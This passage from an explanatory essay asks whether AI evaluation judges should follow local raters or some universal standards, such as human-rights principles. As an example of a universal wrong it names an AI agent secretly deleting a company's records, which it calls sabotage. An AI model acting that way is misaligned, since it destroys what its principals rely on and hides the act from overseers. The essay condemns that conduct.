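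These projects give people outside the companies some influence, but they leave the cultural question largely open. An American panel can't represent people in Kenya or Thailand, and a thousand people spread around the world include few from any one country. The companies also decide which suggestions to adopt.

### Should some standards be the same everywhere?

Some standards shouldn't depend on local opinion. If an AI agent secretly deletes a company's records, it has committed sabotage wherever the company is, and a judge shouldn't excuse this because five local raters were lenient. The same applies when a majority would deny a minority basic rights. In such cases, low agreement with local raters may be a reason to examine the raters rather than retrain the judge.

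It is hard to decide which standards belong on the list. Rahman and Salam argue that developers treated being helpful, honest and harmless as universal principles and avoided deciding what to do when legitimate values conflict. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that efforts to make models helpful and harmless have often taken a Western perspective. It tests models against human rights principles instead of one country's average opinion. These principles have a better claim to apply everywhere than a company's preferences do, though people still dispute how to balance one right against another.

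Applying even a universal rule takes local knowledge. "Don't demean people because of their background" can apply in every country, but a phrase that is harmless in one may be a serious insult in another. A judge needs raters from each country to show it what breaks the rule, even if they don't decide whether the rule applies. The raters' own standards should count for much more in advice about when to correct a manager, because countries' customs can differ and still be reasonable.
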